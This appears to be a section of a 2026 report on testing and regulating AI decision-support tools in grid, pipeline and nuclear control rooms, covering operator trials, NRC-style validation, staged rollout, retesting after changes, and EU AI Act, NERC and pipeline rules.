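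*Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes similar training, in which people sort and annotate a model's correct and incorrect classifications. It also reports on simulator training with operators from four utilities, during which a trainer paused to question them about the state of the grid and rated their awareness from 1 to 5. These ratings missed much of the operators' thinking, because they moved quickly from working out what was happening to deciding what to do about it.

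The next course will therefore also record which displays operators open after an event and compare them with an ideal sequence. Suppose the ideal sequence is the alarm list, network diagram, voltages and generation, but an operator opens the alarm list, generation, network diagram and weather. The two sequences contain five different displays and share three, so the content score is 3/5. Two of the three shared displays are in the right relative order, so the order score is 2/3. A trial of an advisory system could use the same scores to see whether recommendations make operators skip displays, but the scores would not show whether operators take in the displays they open.

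### TenneT's evaluation of GridOptions

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions in TenneT's control room with all eight senior operators who use it. Each operator went through 11 small tasks and answered questions about trust in AI. Three of them then carried out larger tasks freely while the researchers recorded what they did. These three also rated the workload and the tool's usability.

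| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the 11 tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust and acceptance | 69 | 8 |
| Usability | 92 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

Four operators completed all the tasks without help. Two needed help only with the substation drawings, two needed it more often, and nobody failed a task. In the recorded sessions, the operators used the tool almost exactly as its designers had expected.

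These results show that operators can use GridOptions, which is already in service. They don't show that operators choose better remedies with it, because the researchers didn't compare the operators' decisions with a best answer or have them work without the tool. The workload score comes from three people in a calm session, two of whom the researchers picked for their excellent results in the first part.

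The test also contained no poor recommendations, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge. Operators sometimes skipped the last step, which was to open the substation drawing and see the exact switching actions, because they already knew the actions. Planting an error in the recommended actions would test whether experienced operators still open the drawing.

### Integrated system validation

The nuclear industry has a much stricter procedure for whole control rooms, called integrated system validation. Crews operate the finished design in a simulator to show that equipment, software, procedures and people together can run the plant safely. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), better known as NUREG-0711, sets out how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews this validation.

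Many of the NRC's validation rules would suit an advisory system. The NRC expects scenarios to include failures of sensors, automation, alarms and displays, sudden rises in workload, and situations designed to cause human errors. Easy or textbook events must not dominate. The people running the validation can't have helped design the system. The participants should be similar to the system's future users, such as licensed operators, and the company shouldn't choose its best crews or people who took part in earlier evaluations. Participants get normal training but no practice in the test scenarios.

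The guide separates pass/fail measures, used to decide whether the design is acceptable, from diagnostic measures, which help explain what went wrong. For a grid, a pass/fail measure might be whether the crew relieved the line within 15 minutes, while workload and screen use would be diagnostic. Companies can base the acceptable level on an engineering requirement, an existing system, several earlier systems or expert judgement. They must also leave a margin, because performance may vary more in service than in the tests.

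By these standards, the trials of ACAT and GridOptions were usability studies, as the researchers intended. Neither trial would justify depending on the tool in an emergency.

The usual criticism of integrated system validation is that it comes too late. Alonso, of the engineering company Tecnatom, writes in a paper in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017) that major problems found at the end of a project can be very hard to fix. The validation also can't examine everything in detail with limited time and few observers, so he wants earlier tests to deal with individual parts. The workshop for which he wrote the paper also asked whether inferential statistics are meaningful in this setting, which is a reasonable question with so few crews.

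NEA's *Multi-Stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019) proposes a series of validations, from early concepts to the working plant. It cites the control room of South Korea's APR1400 reactor, which went through eight preliminary rounds of validation between 1998 and 2010 before the final one. *Measurement sufficiency versus completeness*, a paper on modernising nuclear control rooms, also favours evaluating early and repeatedly, and using the results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

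Results from different stages of testing can't simply be added together. Experts who reviewed the NEA proposal doubted that anyone could pool raw data from different stages, and the final version combines the conclusions from each stage instead. Similarly, a company testing an advisory system can't add 300 simulated bursts to 20 trials with operators and report 320 successes, because the simulations and the operator trials measured different things.

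### Limited use with a way back

Even after these tests, the company should start by using only a small part of the system. The system might show operators only overload warnings for one region, on weekday shifts when an extra engineer is in the room. Recommendations could stay hidden until the warnings have proved useful. The company keeps measuring the same six things, now with real decisions.

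The utility should also decide beforehand what would make it stop the test. Reasons might include more than two false warnings a shift for a week, an accepted recommendation that makes an overload worse, or a failure that nobody notices for ten minutes. The shift supervisor should be able to switch the output off without asking anyone. Without these rules, a manager who has spent two years on the project may put off stopping the test.

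Switching the system off is safe only if operators can still work without it. The old displays and alarms therefore stay, and crews regularly practise without the new system. The NRC lists running old and new equipment side by side as one way to modernise a control room. The old equipment serves as a backup while staff find faults in the new, and people often prefer familiar displays under stress. But the two systems may show different values for the same measurement, and a crew may work less well together if some members trust the old system and others trust the new one.

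Operators' actions will distort the record, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without them, as they did for the replay. Comparing weeks with and without the system would help, if the company chose the weeks at random and the work was safe either way.

Limited use can't show that the system will cope with a disaster. If a pipeline ruptures once in ten years, a successful first year is almost no evidence of how the system will handle a rupture. Some experts at NEA's workshop also worried that continuing validation after operation begins would make it unclear when a control room counts as validated. A company can avoid this by recording its decision, and the evidence for it, each time it extends the system to a new region, a night shift or a new kind of output.

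### What to retest after a change

A test result applies to the version of the system that engineers tested, on the network as it was at the time. NEA advises retesting after a design change unless the company can show that the change doesn't affect performance or that earlier tests covered it. For an advisory system, which tests are needed depends on what changed.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Results that may still hold |
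|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Warning counts and timely signals, from stored probabilities; operators' responses | Calibration |
| Model | Replay, simulated events and silent running; simulator trials if the advice or its errors differ | Checks of data links, if those are the same |
| Grid, network or plant | Simulated events, calibration and silent running for the affected area | Results for areas the change doesn't affect |
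| Sensors or data links | Silent running and failure tests | Operators' responses to correct messages |
| Wording or layout | Simulator trials | Detection results |

A new threshold can change how operators respond, even though it looks like the smallest change. If the system has stored every probability, including those that led to silence, engineers can recalculate the number of warnings in minutes, but they can't use those probabilities to predict how operators will respond. If earlier trials covered thresholds of 2% and 5% with good results, a move from 4% to 3% probably needs only close monitoring, while a move to 1% needs a new trial because it falls outside that range.

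A new model can miss fewer problems overall but still miss some that the old one caught. Suppose the old model missed 12 of 300 replayed problems and the new one misses 9, including 6 that the old one caught. Operators who have learned where the old model was weak won't be watching for those six. Engineers should compare the two models case by case and run the new one silently alongside the old one before switching. They should also set aside some test events that developers never see, because a model adjusted ten times to pass the same 300 cases may do poorly on others.

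A supplier that hosts a language model may replace it even if the utility changes nothing, so the contract should fix the version and require notice of a new one. The utility can also run the same set of past incidents through the model every night and compare the answers to detect unannounced changes.

The NRC calls for a new integrated validation when a modification may change operators' tasks, make them more demanding, or affect displays and procedures in ways that could harm performance. Validation may not be necessary for minor changes that should have little effect on workload or errors. By that standard, moving the system from warnings to recommendations would require a new trial with operators, but correcting one line's rating wouldn't.

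When the grid changes, the archived data no longer match it. A new power plant, for example, can reverse the flow on a line, so the forecasts for that line have no track record under the new conditions. The system should mark the area as one it can't assess until engineers have simulated the new arrangement and monitored the forecasts in silent running. Engineers should repeat these tests when a major line is out for a three-month repair, because the grid is different until the line returns.

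## What laws and standards require

In most places, a utility could skip silent running and simulator trials without breaking any law written for AI. Other rules still apply, such as those on who may run a grid, how pipeline companies manage alarms and how nuclear regulators review control rooms. The European Union has an AI law, but it is unsettled whether its main duties cover systems that only advise.

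### Whether advice is a "safety component" in the EU

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and on the deployer, which here is the utility.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law of July 2026, narrowed the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. The law excludes AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation or convenience. But any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, so a supplier can't avoid the duties just by calling its product an assistant.

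That leaves room for argument about an overload warning. Its immediate purpose is to keep a line in service, but a blackout can endanger people who depend on medical equipment at home.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define "safety component" narrowly. The component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and tools that are merely supportive or informational do not qualify.

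| What the AI does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Warns a grid control room of a likely outage so that the operator can switch loads | No |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |
| Acts as a pressure sensor in a water pressure monitoring system | Yes |
| Predicts a sewage overflow that would affect drinking water | Yes |
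| Predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance | No |

The first two rows could describe the same program. For example, a program that forecasts an overload on line 14 detects an anomaly, supports a decision about load distribution and warns the control room.

The Commission excludes the warning tool because it is only one precaution among several and a wrong warning wouldn't itself cause an outage. That reasoning covers false alarms but not missed overloads. An operator who relies on the tool may watch the line less closely and notice an overload later. The exclusion is still reasonable while conventional alarms and protection remain in place, and the draft tells providers to consider whether a backup would prevent the harm. If a utility later removed those alarms because the AI duplicated them, the reason for the exclusion would no longer hold.

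Under the draft, a system's intended purpose alone determines whether it is high-risk, even if a person stays in charge. A provider may claim an exemption for a system that does a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A supplier can't avoid the high-risk duties by splitting a tool into a detector, a language model and a solver, because parts that jointly influence a decision count as one system.

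The draft also limits the high-risk category to utilities that their government has identified as critical under a separate directive. Two neighbouring water companies could therefore use the same software but have different duties. A supplier may not know which of its customers have been identified as critical, since a utility can demand a compliant product without revealing its status. Crude oil refineries and the nuclear parts of power stations fall outside this part of the Act.

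The European Commission (2026) states that the guidelines containing these examples aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft appeared in May, before the new definition became law, so the examples could change. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software supplier, the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

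### Oversight and automation bias

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret and disregard its output, and stop it safely. Stopping an advisory system silences it, which is safe only if everyone in the control room knows it is off.

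Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a person's decision. Awareness may not be enough, since many students in a simulated spacecraft experiment followed wrong advice despite a warning about automation bias.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how the law divides responsibility for automation bias. Its journal version concludes that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and it discusses how hard the awareness duty would be to enforce. In the simulated chemical plant, an extra task changed how people responded to alarms. In a control room, the utility decides how many tasks an operator has, and the supplier may never see the room.

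The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the utility to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need. The utility must monitor the system, inform affected workers before using it, and suspend its use if it appears to present a risk. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is short for rare problems. A water company that deleted its logs after six months would have no record of last winter's burst mains when it prepared for the next winter.

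Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act come closest to requiring the measurements a control room needs. The provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance, and declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't set the thresholds or require the provider to test the system with working operators. A provider could therefore declare a high overall accuracy for a burst detector whose warnings are nearly all false.

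### When the EU duties apply

The high-risk duties for utilities were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply with the duties. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on quality management for providers, had appeared and that the rest were still in development.

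Systems already in service on 2 December 2027 don't have to meet the high-risk requirements unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some city-run water services, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private grid company that installs a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the requirements. If replacing the model behind the same screen counts as a significant change, the company would have to comply once it did so.

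Providers and deployers of any advisory system, high-risk or not, must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Since July, they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### North American grid rules

NERC's reliability standards bind grid companies in the United States once the federal energy regulator has approved them. NERC has also published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, but it isn't a standard, so companies don't have to follow it. According to the American Public Power Association, the white paper describes a surge of research and new products alongside an increasingly complex power system.

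The standards regulate people and tasks more than kinds of software. Companies must use NERC-certified operators for real-time reliability tasks. A company that runs transmission lines must act to keep its area reliable or instruct others to act, and a recommendation from software doesn't relieve it of that duty. If a new tool changes a reliability task, the company has six months to verify that each operator can perform the changed task, so an operator could use the tool for almost that long before anyone checks.

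An advisory system in a separate window isn't an alarm processor, so it could freeze without triggering the duty to notify operators.

NERC's cybersecurity standards may apply to the same software. They cover equipment whose loss or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes, and a company can't exclude equipment because it has a backup. The EU's draft, however, treats a backup as a reason to exclude a system. The NERC standards protect an advisory system from intruders but don't limit how often it may be wrong.

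### Pipeline control rooms

The US pipeline regulator's rules deal much more directly with what reaches the operator. The regulator issued these control room management rules in December 2009, before the spill near Marshall, but companies didn't have to follow them until 2011 and 2012. The rules call the person at the desk a "controller" and the company an "operator".

The company must have a written alarm management plan. Every month it must identify safety-related points that gave false alarms, had their alarms inhibited, or had stopped sending readings to the control system. At least once a year it must verify the alarm settings and review the plan. It must also train controllers to recognise abnormal conditions, using a simulator or a tabletop exercise.

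Each year, the company must also monitor the content and volume of all activity directed at each controller, to make sure controllers have enough time to respond to alarms. This activity includes phone calls, paperwork, and warnings from an AI tool, even if those warnings never enter the alarm statistics. Total activity is a better basis for an attention budget than a count of alarms, although the rules let the company decide how much is too much.

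Software that infers oil pipeline leaks from flow and pressure readings must comply with an industry recommended practice on operation, testing, record keeping and training. A tool that only issues warnings can therefore be subject to binding rules even if it isn't called AI. The rules don't specify the smallest leak the software must detect or what share of its warnings may be false.

### Guidance on industrial AI and nuclear plants

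In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in several other countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to test AI before using it on live equipment, keep people involved in decisions, and plan for the AI to fail. They also warn that relying on AI can erode the manual skills people need when it is unavailable, and they strongly advise against letting language models make safety decisions. A language model that only suggests an action doesn't formally make the decision, but an operator with two minutes to respond may have little choice but to accept the suggestion.

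Nuclear guidance addresses advice more directly. The NRC's 2023 AI strategic plan separates software that only offers insight from software whose recommendations, vetted and carried out by a person, could affect plant safety. A 2024 paper by the American, British and Canadian regulators suggests matching the scrutiny to the AI's autonomy and the consequences of its failure. Neither document is binding. The NRC's guide to reviewing control rooms isn't binding in itself either, but a company that needs the regulator's approval can hardly avoid it. It is also the only document here that sets out full trials with representative crews.

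| Rule or guidance | Binding? | False warnings | Display of uncertainty | Silence | Testing with operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 | Declared accuracy, no limit | Overseers must be able to interpret output | Overseers must be able to notice malfunctions | Testing, but not necessarily with operators |
| EU AI Act, other advisory systems | Literacy duty only | No | No | No | No |
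| NERC standards | Yes | No | Quality of readings only | Failure of the alarm processor | Checks on operators' skills, not on the tool |
| NERC white paper | No | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |
| US pipeline rules | Yes | Monthly review, no limit | No | Inhibited alarms and missing readings | Training exercises, not trials of the tool |
| December 2025 guidance | No | No limit | General advice on understanding AI | Plans for failure | Testing before live use |
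| NRC review guide | Through the approval process | In test scenarios | Not specifically | In test scenarios | Yes |

### A warning-only assistant under these rules

Suppose a grid company buys an assistant that warns of overloads like the one on line 14 but never recommends an action. It gives six false warnings a shift and misses a third of real overloads. One afternoon its forecast stops updating for 90 minutes while the "running" light stays green.

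In the EU, the supplier describes the product as a precaution against outages, which matches the Commission's low-risk example. The company therefore has no duty under the AI Act to test the assistant, keep its logs or tell operators how often it is wrong. It does have to support operators' AI literacy, but a general training course might be enough. If the supplier had described the product as supporting decisions on grid stability, the high-risk duties would probably apply from December 2027.

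In the United States, certified operators remain responsible for the line, and the company must have a working alarm processor. If both conditions are met, the frozen forecast does not necessarily violate any of the NERC standards described here. The December 2025 guidance, which is voluntary, would have led a careful company to plan for the failure.

Testing and record-keeping rules would apply to the equivalent leak detector on an oil pipeline, and a monthly review should pick up its false alarms. Rules can therefore cover tools that only give advice, so the gap in the grid's rules is avoidable.

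### Fixed limits or limits for each site

A fixed limit is easy to inspect and hard to dispute. PJM's operators know they have 15 minutes to relieve a line, and an auditor can check the log. Without a number, a utility can call almost any result acceptable. The International Society of Automation (2025) has proposed "bright-line criteria" for acceptable uses of AI in industrial control. Clear limits would also let buyers compare products.

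A single numerical limit doesn't suit false warnings, however, because the share of warnings that are right depends on how often bursts occur. Suppose a regulator required at least 20% of warnings to be right, and a burst detector had a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. If 1 check in 10,000 occurs during a burst, about 9% of warnings would be right and the detector would fail the requirement. In an older network with ten times as many bursts, about 49% would be right and the same detector would pass. The first utility could meet the limit by raising its warning threshold, but it would then miss more bursts. A matching limit on misses would be hard to enforce because a single utility has few real bursts to count.

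Each site should set its own limits on false warnings and missed events before testing, and record the test results. The AI Act already requires something similar from providers of high-risk systems, and regulators could extend that duty to warning-only tools without imposing the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems.

Fixed limits make more sense for requirements that don't depend on how common problems are, such as how long a system may be down before operators know about it. If FirstEnergy had met a ten-minute limit in 2003, its operators would have learned by 14:24 that their alarms had stalled, eight minutes before AEP's first call.
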